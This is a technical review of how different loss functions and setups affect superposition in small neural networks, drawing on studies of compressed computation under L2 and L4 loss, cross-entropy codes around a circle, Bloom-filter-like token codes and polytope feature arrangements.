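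## Losses that punish large errors more than squared error does

With a linear readout and squared error, sharing dimensions and dedicating them give the same loss when the features are uncorrelated and equally important. Their losses can differ if the loss function raises each error to a power q other than 2. The example is again three features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time at value 1 and the pseudoinverse as the readout. The table gives the loss summed over the three outputs and averaged over the three inputs.

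| Arrangement | Non-zero errors over all three inputs | L1 | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | nine of size 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/27 |
| One dedicated, two on a single axis | four of size 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Two dedicated, one ignored | one of size 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The squared errors in each row add up to 1. The triangle splits this total into nine squared errors of 1/9, the shared axis splits it into four of 1/4, and ignoring a feature leaves a single squared error of 1. An L^q loss raises each squared error to the power q/2, so many small errors give a lower loss than one large error with the same total squared error when q is above 2, and a higher loss when q is below 2. Under L1, the triangle does no better than a network that always outputs zero.

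The pseudoinverse is the best readout for squared error, so another readout could conceivably change the order for other powers. It doesn't. Three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so there are numbers u_1, u_2 and u_3, not all zero, with u_1W_1 + u_2W_2 + u_3W_3 = 0. For any linear readout, the errors e_1, e_2 and e_3 that output i makes on the three inputs must satisfy

u_1e_1 + u_2e_2 + u_3e_3 = u_i

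Hölder's inequality gives the smallest sum of |e_j|^q that meets this condition. Adding up the three outputs and averaging over the inputs gives a lowest possible loss of

(1/3) (‖u‖_q / ‖u‖_q′)^q, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1

‖u‖_q is the q-th root of Σ|u_i|^q. The vector u is proportional to (1, 1, 1) for the triangle, (0, 1, 1) for the shared axis and (0, 0, 1) for the code with an ignored feature. These vectors reproduce the table. The loss is lowest when all the |u_i| are equal if q is above 2, and when only one of them is non-zero if q is below 2, so power 2 is the exact boundary in this example. The same argument works for any n features in n − 1 dimensions.

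The difference grows with the size of the code. In the earlier example of 10,000 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the fourth powers of the false signals add up to about 0.03, compared with about 10 for their squares. The best output for the active feature is therefore about 0.76 under L4, compared with 0.09 under squared error.

Capacity also has diminishing returns under L4. In a code with many features, the interference from an active feature is small at each output, so its fourth powers add little to the loss. With the pseudoinverse as the readout, a feature with leverage h (its share of the hidden space) has a loss of about (1 − h)⁴. The marginal value of leverage is therefore about 4(1 − h)³, which falls from 4 to 0 as h goes from 0 to 1, whereas under squared error it stays at 1.

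### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

The choice of power mattered in a dispute about networks that compute with their features. A network performs computation in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, relying on only a few inputs being active at once. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that appeared to do something very similar, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

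The network has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and the target for each input x_i is x_i + ReLU(x_i). A fixed random matrix assigns each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a residual connection adds the embedded input to their output. The transpose of the embedding matrix maps the sum to 100 outputs. The residual connection is meant to supply x_i, leaving the neurons to compute ReLU(x_i). Training minimises squared error.

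The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss and used several neurons for each function. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than computation in superposition, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

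Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual connection. Random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions are not quite perpendicular, and their dot products are typically about 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore adds a little of every other input to each output, and the neurons have to correct for it. In effect, they learn the target

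ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M has zeros on its diagonal and the dot products, with their signs reversed, everywhere else.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network of 50 ReLU neurons on this target, which let them vary M. A random M gave a similar advantage, and a random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly. With no mixing (M = 0) and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the solution that ignores half the functions. To test whether mixing mattered only because it helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its loss quickly returned to that of the solution that ignores half the functions.

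The projection argument for linear readouts helps explain these results, because the outputs are a linear readout of 50 neurons. When only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, the squared errors over the 100 possible inputs add up to at least 100 − 50 = 50, whatever the neurons compute. The obvious solution reaches this limit, so without mixing, sharing neurons can't lower the squared error on such inputs.

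With mixing, the neurons have to reproduce the matrix I + M for positive inputs instead of the identity matrix I. Some directions of I + M are stronger than others, so the network can keep the 50 strongest and lose only the weaker ones.

A rough calculation shows that this effect is large enough. Assume a symmetric random M whose entries have standard deviation σ, one active feature at a time, and neurons that stay silent for negative inputs. The lowest possible loss is then about

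(1/6) (0.5 − 0.85σ√n + 1.5σ²n)

For n = 100, this falls from 0.083 without mixing to about 0.063 at σ = 0.028, then rises again. Bhagat and colleagues found that the loss fell until σ reached about 0.03 and then rose. They also found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. For a symmetric M, this subspace contains the strongest directions of I + M.

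The calculation ignores the fact that neurons that output zero for negative inputs can't have negative input weights. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from a factorisation of M with non-negative input weights. These weights also beat the obvious solution, but by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the complete mechanism is still unresolved. The result for M = 0 is better supported, because the projection argument predicts it for the sparsest inputs and a later study reproduced it with ten networks.

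### Changing the power

In that later study, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the same 50-neuron network with different powers of the error as the loss. Each of the 100 features was active with probability 0.02, so inputs had two active features on average.

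Under L2, the networks learned half the functions almost perfectly and the rest not at all. Under every higher power Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried (2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8), the networks learned all 100 functions about equally well. They measured this with the coefficient of variation of the features' squared errors, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.999 for L2, and would be 1 if half the features had no error and the other half all had the same error. For the higher powers it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 between runs. They tried no power below 2 and none between 2 and 2.5, so the results are consistent with a boundary at 2 but don't locate it exactly.

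In the networks trained with L4, the input weights fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights on only five to seven neurons, which form its codeword. When one feature is active with a positive value, the neurons in its codeword fire, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons at zero. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features, so it responds to all of them.

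A swap test confirmed that the codewords identify the features. For every pair of features with equally long codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity that one feature produced and moved it onto the neurons in the other feature's codeword. The strongest output was then always the other feature's.

The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors, is 0.996, and replacing the trained readout with the scaled pseudoinverse raises the L4 loss by only 15 per cent.

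The network's outputs are systematically too small, at about 0.81 times the correct value when one feature is active and positive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute this to interference, because shrinking every output also shrinks the false signals on inactive features. An idealised linear code gives a similar figure. If 100 features in 50 dimensions all overlap equally, each false signal is about a tenth of the true one, and the best output for an active feature of size 1 is 0.82 under L4 and 0.5 under squared error. The close match is partly luck, since the trained network uses ReLU neurons and often has several features active at once.

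### Three numbers and what they leave out

Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe most of the network. Let B be a table with one row per neuron and one column per feature, containing 1 where the neuron belongs to the feature's codeword and 0 elsewhere. The simplified network has

W_in = aB + b(1 − B), W_out = c W_in⁺

where a is the weight inside a codeword, b is the weight outside it, c is the scale of the readout, and W_in⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_in. With the best a, b and c, its L4 loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. The solution that ignores half the functions has a loss about 28 times that of the trained network. Giving the ignored outputs a constant offset only reduces this to about 26 times.

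Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed one part at a time. In the designed codes below, every codeword has five neurons. In the balanced ones, every neuron also belongs to the same number of codewords.

| Input weights | Readout | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Balanced codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
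| Random codewords with reduced overlaps, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Balanced codewords with reduced overlaps, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, each weight fitted separately | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained freely | 1.06 |

The particular codewords that training finds don't seem to be special, because a balanced code designed to have small overlaps does just as well. Reducing the overlaps matters more, because they determine how strongly two features interfere when both are active, and L4 puts most of its weight on the largest errors.

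The remaining 13 per cent comes from the individual input weights and the details of the readout, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation inside codewords. The fitted weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron has the same load, so this pattern may not be a way of balancing the load, although it looks like one.

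The codewords don't depend on removing the random embedding. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored the embedding but left out the residual connection, they obtained the same codeword lengths and nearly identical weights. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the coefficient of variation was still only 0.06. They didn't check for codewords at that size, so the errors were even but the same mechanism may not have produced them.

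Shi and colleagues warn against concluding that storing features and computing with them require different losses. Squared error already leads to sharing in the original autoencoder, and only this task led to the all-or-nothing solution. The position of the ReLU may explain the difference better. The original autoencoder applies a ReLU after its readout, as does the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, which also shared neurons under squared error. In the compressed-computation network, the ReLUs come before a linear readout, so the lower bound from the projection argument applies. The quadratic network also has no ReLU at its output, but the bound doesn't apply to it because it has only one output instead of one for each feature.

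The bound doesn't explain why L2 training reaches the all-or-nothing solution instead of a tied code that shares neurons. The outcome must depend on inputs with several active features or on the training dynamics.

### Even codes, trained and untrained

Borobia and colleagues examined the same task in 400 networks, each with 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features. In an earlier set of networks with 50 neurons and 100 features, they compared the leverages of individual features, which must average 0.5 in every code.

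| Code | Lowest leverage | Highest leverage | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L4 | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.017 |
| Untrained random code | 0.393 | 0.626 | 0.092 |
| Trained with L2 | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.867 |

The L2 networks give some features almost a full dimension and others almost nothing, while the L4 networks give all features nearly equal shares. The untrained random code also has fairly even leverages, so evenness alone doesn't prove that a network has learned a good code.

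Borobia and colleagues make the same point with a measure of interference. They rescale each output so that it responds with strength 1 to its own feature, then find the lowest average squared interference any linear readout of the code can achieve. They divide this by the lowest value possible for any code with the same numbers of features and dimensions. The ratio equals 1 exactly when all leverages are equal. With twice as many features as neurons, the ratio was between 18.6 and 32.3 for the L2 networks, depending on their width, at most 1.0006 for the L4 networks, and at most 1.019 for the random codes.

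The ratio is so large for L2 because a feature with leverage h has a minimum interference of 1/h − 1, which is 1 when h is 0.5 but more than 100 when h is 0.009. But a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the features are distinguishable, because features with identical vectors can also have equal leverages.

A stricter test does show a benefit from L4 training. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes undetectable by any linear score with a threshold. They assumed each feature is either 0 or 1 and considered the worst possible combination. With 50 neurons and 100 features, detection was always possible with up to four active features in a typical L4 code and up to three in a random one. In the L2 codes, detection could fail with only one active feature.

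With 400 neurons and 800 features, the corresponding numbers were ten, eight and one. The L4 codes' relative advantage over random codes shrank steadily as width increased. Borobia and colleagues trained all widths for the same number of steps, so they can't tell whether the decline reflects a real limit or too little training.

In the networks with 50 neurons, the mean squared error was higher after L4 training (0.00119) than after L2 training (0.00083). With an activation probability of 0.01, ignoring half the functions gives an error of almost exactly 0.00083. The L2 networks therefore did well on the loss they were trained on, but lost half the features.

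Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 published matrices from larger models. Twenty-four were the decoders of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a language model's internal activity with a combination of a few directions from a long list. The other 16 came from the neuron layers of a single language model. All 40 had more uneven leverages than random codes of the same shape, with ratios between 1.006 and 1.20.

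One comparison suggests that the unevenness comes from what a model has learned. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a small language model had ratios of at most 1.0065 in all ten layers tested, below those for the trained model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't test the effect of the loss because nobody trained matching versions with L2 and L4. The excess is also tiny compared with that of the small L2 networks.

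### Shared neurons with a squared-type loss

Squared error doesn't always lead to dedicated neurons when the readout is linear. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the logical AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 binary inputs, usually with three inputs active at a time. The standard network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout. The loss was the root of a weighted mean squared error, with some weight decay. In the trained networks, every neuron contributed to every output.

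Each neuron's input weights took only two values. Typically about three quarters of them were near 0.1 and the rest were near −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows:

| Weights on the two inputs | Neither active | First active | Second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
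| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25. Multiplying by 4 gives the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout can average over many neurons in each group. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance of the remaining noise is proportional to s²/m when s inputs are active and the layer has m neurons. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, especially in narrow networks. One such solution output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

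This setup doesn't meet the conditions for a tie for several reasons, the most important being how the loss is weighted. With three active inputs, three pairs have both members active, 291 have one and 4,656 have none. Newgas weighted the errors so that these three groups would count equally overall. An error on a pair with both inputs active therefore counts 97 times as much as one on a pair with a single active input, and 1,552 times as much as one on a pair with none, so false signals on inactive outputs add relatively little to the loss.

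Even mild weighting of this kind favours sharing in the example of three features in two dimensions. If errors on the active feature count twice as much as errors on the others, the best loss is 2/5 for the triangle and 2/3 for the code that ignores a feature. The outputs in the AND task are also correlated, because pairs with an input in common tend to be active together.

Newgas suggests that weight decay also encourages dense circuits because it rewards spreading a computation over many neurons, but spreading alone doesn't reduce the penalty. Suppose one neuron with an input weight and an output weight of 1 passes on a signal. Replacing it with k neurons whose weights are all 1/√k changes neither the signal nor the sum of squared weights. Any reduction in the penalty must come from many outputs reusing the same input weights, which is possible in this task because 4,950 outputs depend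 on only 100 inputs.

A shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason for the sharing, because Newgas found the same dense pattern in networks with enough neurons for every pair to have its own. Freezing the input weights at random values led to a similar readout, and training them to take two values improved the loss only by a constant factor. Hänni and co-authors, cited by Shi and colleagues, proved that suitable random layers already make all pairwise ANDs readable. Random mixing in the first layer may therefore cause much of the sharing, with training mainly fitting the readout.

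How errors are counted also affects how wide a layer must be, even without training. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store n binary features as random vectors and compute the AND of every pair with a thresholded linear score. If the number of active features, k, grows much more slowly than any power of n, a width of about 2k log n is enough to make every output correct with high probability. Bringing the expected number of wrong outputs to zero takes about 4k log n. All the outputs depend on the same stored vector, so a rare bad draw can make many of them wrong at once, which raises the expected number even though most draws produce no errors.

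## Classification losses and losses that score only the active feature

If 100 uncorrelated features share two dimensions equally, a linear readout recovers only 2 per cent of each feature's variance. But if only one feature is active at a time, the same readout can give the active feature the highest output on every input. A loss that rewards correct ranking instead of correct values can therefore favour packing many more features into a layer.

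### Any number of features around a circle

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, works this way. It treats the outputs as scores s_1, …, s_n and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

q_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l)

If feature i is active, the loss is −log q_i, which equals

log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − s_i))

A classification loss depends only on the differences between scores. A false signal of 5 on an inactive feature adds almost nothing to the loss if the active feature scores 15, whereas squared error would penalise both outputs heavily.

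Suppose n embedding vectors of length r are evenly spaced around a circle, and the readout is Wᵀ with no bias. When feature i is active with value 1, it scores r², and a feature at an angle θ from it scores r² cos θ. The active feature beats its nearest neighbours by

r² (1 − cos(2π/n))

This gap is positive for every n, so the right feature always ranks first. As r grows, the gap grows and the loss goes to zero.

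| Features | Angle between neighbours | Score gap at length 1 | Probability of the right feature at length 1 | Length needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.69 | 0.43 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 36° | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.002 | 0.02 | 52 |

Each of the n features on the circle has capacity 2/n, so their total capacity is still 2. Cross-entropy lowers the capacity each feature needs without raising the total.

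A small capacity is enough to identify the active feature only if the features' directions differ. Suppose 50 features have the vector (r, 0) and the other 50 have (0, r). Every feature again has capacity 0.02, and under squared error with the best linear readout, this code has the same loss as the circle. Under cross-entropy, the loss can't fall below log 50, or about 3.9, because the network can't distinguish between the 50 features in a group.

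The ranking on the circle also stays the same when the active feature's size changes, because with no bias every score scales in proportion to that size. With 100 features and vectors of length 52, halving the size lowers the probability of the right feature from 99 to 88 per cent. The ReLU code with 100 directions, by comparison, outputs zero for any feature smaller than 0.998.

If the readout has a bias and active features always have the value 1, even one dimension can separate any number of features. For example, if feature i is at the number i on a line and output j is 2jh − j², where h is the hidden value, then activating feature i makes output j equal to i² − (i − j)², which is largest at j = i. Without a bias, one dimension can separate only two features, one on each side of zero.

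### Short vectors, noise and features that occur together

These codes depend heavily on long vectors. With 100 features on the circle and vectors of length 1, the network still ranks the correct feature first but gives it a probability of only 2 per cent. To keep the probability fixed as the number of features n grows, the squared length has to grow roughly as n², so any penalty or limit on the weights restricts how many features the network can usefully separate.

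Noise can cause errors even when only the ranking matters. Adding Gaussian noise to each hidden coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the vectors' length, makes the wrong one of the 100 features rank first about 0.2 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, this happens more than half the time. Longer vectors help only if the noise doesn't grow in proportion.

Rounding has a similar effect. Shi and colleagues give a general limit of (1 + 2R/δ)^m different messages for a layer whose m coordinates lie between −R and R and can be distinguished only if they differ by at least δ. For two dimensions with R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 40,000 messages. A circle of radius 1 fits only about 628 points spaced 0.01 apart.

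The circle fails almost completely when two features are active. The sum of their vectors points halfway between them, where there is usually an inactive feature. Of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features, only the 100 pairs of neighbours rank correctly. In another 50 pairs, the vectors point in opposite directions and cancel. For the remaining 4,800, an inactive feature ranks first.

More dimensions solve this. Shi and colleagues review a theorem by Garg and co-authors that a width of order k² log n is enough for a linear code and a linear readout to reproduce every input with at most k active features to within a fixed error. If features are 0 or 1 and the error is below 1/2, every active feature then ranks above every inactive one. Garg and co-authors also prove that reproducing the values requires nearly this width, at least when k grows no faster than log n, but their lower bound doesn't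 rule out a narrower layer that gets only the ranking right.

### More classes than dimensions

Research on image classifiers provides a theory of which arrangement cross-entropy leads to. Each input has exactly one correct class, so classes are like features that are never active together. When a layer has enough dimensions, training tends to bring all the hidden vectors for a class to one point and to space the points for different classes equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to layers with more classes than dimensions.

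In their theory, the hidden vectors can take any position on a sphere of radius 1, as if the earlier layers could compute anything. The readout vectors also have length 1. The network divides its scores by a temperature τ before computing probabilities. This is equivalent to giving both sets of vectors a length of 1/√τ, so a small τ has the same effect as long vectors.

As τ approaches zero, the loss depends almost entirely on the smallest gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. Jiang and colleagues prove that the readout vectors then form what they call a softmax code. This arrangement maximizes the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them.

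In two dimensions, the softmax code spaces the class vectors evenly around a circle. The distance from each point to the line joining its two neighbours is 1 − cos(2π/n), which equals the score gap when the vectors have length 1. With at most m + 1 classes in m dimensions, the code is a regular simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. For more than m + 1 and up to 2m classes, the best distance is 1, and vectors in opposite directions along perpendicular axes achieve it. A model with an output ReLU and squared error can also use these antipodal pairs, up to the same limit of 2m. A model with cross-entropy can exceed 2m and still reach zero loss with one active feature, but the score gaps are smaller.

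A slightly wider layer allows larger gaps. Jiang and colleagues derive a lower bound that guarantees a distance of 0.17 for 100 classes in ten dimensions, compared with 0.002 in two. Vectors of length 7.4, rather than 52, would then be enough for a 99 per cent probability. For a fixed gap, the required width grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of classes.

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier with 100 classes, after narrowing its last hidden layer to ten dimensions. The smallest distance came close to the theoretical optimum only at low temperatures, where the classifier was also more accurate. With 30 classes in two dimensions and weight decay in place of fixed lengths, however, the vectors had unequal lengths and were unevenly spaced. The same happened when they replaced the image network with freely adjustable hidden vectors, so a lack of flexibility in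 the network wasn't the cause. The evenly spaced circle is therefore a result for cross-entropy with fixed lengths and a low temperature.

The theory doesn't determine which class goes where. The assignment makes no difference in toy data with interchangeable features, but it mattered for photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. In all five runs with two hidden dimensions, the network put cats next to dogs. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the readout so that cats and dogs were on opposite sides, accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with about 92 per cent for the other two arrangements.

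### Four losses on the same small networks

Linda and Phil compared cross-entropy with three other losses on linear autoencoders with two hidden dimensions, separate input and output weights, and no biases. The inputs had three, four or five features, with exactly one active at a time. In a further experiment, two of five features were active. They trained five networks for each combination of loss and data.

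With one active feature, squared error was the only loss that gave no clear pattern, and its embedding vectors often nearly coincided. L4 kept vectors away from each other's opposites as well as from each other, because it penalises negative and positive interference equally. Linda and Phil judged cross-entropy arguably the best at producing superposition.

Binary cross-entropy, the fourth loss, produced superposition with three features. With four or five, the networks represented two features in roughly perpendicular directions and did not represent the others. Linda and Phil's suggested explanation is that this loss penalizes positive interference especially heavily.

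Binary cross-entropy treats each feature as a separate yes-or-no prediction. It converts each feature's score s into a probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)) that the feature is active, and adds up the penalties for all the outputs. An inactive feature therefore has to score below zero, not just below the active feature.

Without a bias, an output is positive on one side of a line through the origin and negative on the other. For a feature's vector to be alone on the positive side, the angle between its two neighbours, measured across the vector, must exceed 180 degrees. These angles add up to 720 degrees over all n features, because each gap between adjacent vectors is counted twice. So n × 180 must be less than 720, and at most three features can meet the condition.

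With more than three features, leaving some of them almost unrepresented can lower the loss. Suppose two features have long vectors and the others all share one very short vector. When one of the others is active, the network can rule out the two features with long vectors and spread its prediction across the features that share the short vector. The loss below is summed over the outputs and averaged over the inputs.

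| Features | Lowest loss for an evenly spaced circle | Loss approached by representing two and neglecting the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 2.59 | 1.15 |

When three features are evenly spaced on a circle, the loss goes to zero as the weights grow. These calculations match all three sets of runs with one active feature.

A bias in the readout would remove the obstacle. The dividing line would no longer have to pass through the origin, so it could separate any one point on the circle from all the others, and the loss could approach zero for any number of features. Linda and Phil point out that a network without a bias can create one by keeping a neuron constant. This uses a small fraction of a wide layer but half of a layer with two neurons. Their runs therefore show how binary cross-entropy behaves in a very narrow network without biases and are weak evidence that the loss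 discourages superposition in general.

None of the losses produced a tidy arrangement when two features were active. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't fit this case because it assumes a single right answer. Linda and Phil's code would count only one of the two active features as correct and penalise the network for a high score on the other.

### Counting only the error on one feature

A 2025 experiment on LessWrong used a loss that ignores most of the outputs altogether. The network was a tied autoencoder with 100 features, two hidden dimensions, biases and no ReLU. Each training input had one target feature t with a size between 0 and 1. Other features could also be active, but at no more than a tenth of the target's maximum size. The loss was the squared error on the target alone:

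(x_t − x′_t)²

To test the trained network, the experimenters activated each feature on its own and checked whether the corresponding output was the largest. In a run where more than 99 per cent of the training inputs contained at least one other active feature, 31 of the 100 features passed. When no other features were active during training, they found it fairly easy to get more than 50 to pass.

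The experimenters attributed the failures to neighbouring vectors that were slightly longer. At a spacing of 3.6 degrees, a neighbour only 0.2 per cent longer than the correct vector can score higher. The network could therefore give nearly all the features different directions and still rank many of them incorrectly.

One commenter, whose group had tried almost the same loss, objected that it makes the task unrealistically easy. A network has to store features and also read them out with little interference, but this loss doesn't penalise false signals on inactive outputs. One of the experimenters agreed that the experiment worked because it selected only the target, and that the setting was entirely different from the original linear autoencoder. But the experimenter didn't consider this cheating, because real networks might be able to deal effectively with a lot of interference.

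A simple test supports the objection. If only the target feature is active and there is no bias, its output is ‖W_t‖² x_t, which equals x_t whenever W_t has length 1. All 100 features could therefore share the same unit vector and the loss would still be zero, although no readout could distinguish them.

Adding weak background features changes the loss, but it still doesn't require 100 different directions. If the background features are independent and each output has the best bias, interference adds an amount proportional to

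Σ_{j≠t} (W_t · W_j)²

With vectors of length 1, this sum is 49 for every feature on the evenly spaced circle. It is also 49 if 50 vectors point along one axis and 50 along the other. The two codes have the same loss, although the first has 100 directions and the second has two. The variety of directions in the trained network probably came from its random starting weights.

The experimenters motivated their loss partly by comparing it with cross-entropy, which uses only the probability of the correct class. But that probability has every other feature's score in its denominator, so cross-entropy penalises other features' scores for being close to the correct one, while their loss ignores them. Their experiment shows that a linear network can give many features their own directions in two dimensions, but not that the loss rewards this.

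They also compared their results with those in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), where Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained autoencoders on small, fixed datasets. These networks had two hidden dimensions, 10,000 sparse features and an output ReLU, and the loss was ordinary squared error on all the outputs. With T training examples, the features' embedding vectors looked disordered, but the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with T corners. Each example had a capacity of 2/T.

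Henighan and colleagues note that this could work for any number of perpendicular examples of equal length if the network had infinite numerical precision. Squared error allows it because each memorised example always has the same size and never occurs together with another, as in the ReLU code with a hundred directions. On large datasets, the networks represented five ordinary features as a pentagon instead of memorising examples, and largely ignored the other features.

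### Identifying several active features

If earlier layers can compute any function of the input, a readout can rank several active features correctly from very few dimensions. Number the features 1 to n, and suppose features a and b are active. The scores

s_j = −(j − a)²(j − b)²

are zero for the two active features and at most −1 for all the others. Multiplied out, this is a polynomial in j. The term −j⁴ is the same for every input, so the bias can supply it, and the term −a²b² adds the same amount to every score and can be left out. The remaining three terms are multiples of j, j² and j³, with coefficients that depend only on a and b. Three hidden dimensions are therefore enough for any number of features. But with 100 features, some terms reach nearly 600 million while the gap between an active and an inactive feature can be as small as 1, so tiny errors in the hidden values would spoil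 the ranking.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network on a task of this kind and found a more robust solution. The features are tokens, the units of text that language models predict. Each input contains a fixed number of active tokens with random positive weights. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection, and must assign equal probability to every active token and zero to all others. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target distribution, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant when the target is fixed.

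The trained network's input weights fell into two groups, so that each token had its own small set of positions with large weights. Gibson explains the network with a construction that works in three steps:

1. The input adds up the codes of the active tokens, so a position has a positive value only if it belongs to at least one of those codes.
2. The ReLU layer cuts all the positive values down to about the same level c. It can do this because x − ReLU(x − c) equals x below c and c above it.
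3. Each token's output adds up the values at the positions in its own code. It reaches the highest possible score only if every one of those positions is on.

This is how a Bloom filter works, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses a member of the set, but it sometimes accepts an outsider whose positions all happen to be covered by the members' codes. If random codes use c positions out of m and k tokens are active, the chance of this for any one inactive token is roughly

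(1 − (1 − c/m)^k)^c

With 100 positions in total, 14 positions per code (c = 14) and five active tokens, the chance is about one in 10,000. Doubling both the total number of positions and c reduces it to about one in 100 million. Gibson contrasts this rapid improvement with standard superposition codes, whose errors shrink only as a power of the width.

On rare inputs, the trained network made the expected mistake of giving an extra token, whose code was fully covered, about as much probability as the active ones. It gave much less to tokens with just one uncovered position. Gibson also found that the positions with large positive input weights exactly matched those with negative output weights, as the construction predicts. But the explanation doesn't account for how closely the network equalises the probabilities of the active tokens.

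When the codes of active tokens overlap, fewer positions are on, which makes a false match less likely, although codes still need to differ across the whole vocabulary. In the autoencoder, by contrast, overlap between two active features usually distorts both outputs.

The networks that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with L4 also learned sparse binary codes, but they had to output the size of each active feature. Gibson's network only has to identify which tokens are active, so it can discard their sizes in the second step. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard this as the key difference between the two tasks. They also note that nearly the same details remain unexplained in both cases, including why the large weights within a code are unequal.

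## Which feature arrangements depend on the setup

Embedding vectors can share dimensions in many arrangements. The best known are the regular shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in their autoencoder with an output ReLU and squared error. They gave it 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The number of dimensions per feature is 30 divided by the sum of the squared vector lengths, which is roughly the number of represented features. This ratio fell as the data became sparser, but it levelled off near 1 and again near 1/2, where it stayed over a wide range of sparsity and the features formed antipodal pairs.

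The capacities of individual features clustered at several more values, each of which belongs to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

A square antiprism resembles a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees. Eight electrons that repel each other on a sphere also form this shape, and several of the other shapes are formed by fewer electrons. Five electrons form a triangle around the equator with one electron at each pole. When features took this arrangement in the trained networks, their capacities were 2/3 and 1/2 rather than the 3/5 average for the whole shape. The triangle is perpendicular to the pair at the poles, so its three features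 share two dimensions and the pair shares the third.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that this structure seemed "too elegant to be true". They expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less certain about the geometry. The replications at Redwood Research and OpenAI included the capacity plots but used the same kind of model. Even within that model, the shapes aren't always clean. In a later comment, coauthors Tom Henighan and Chris Olah reported that the shapes often became cleaner when more features had to share the space and when training lasted longer.

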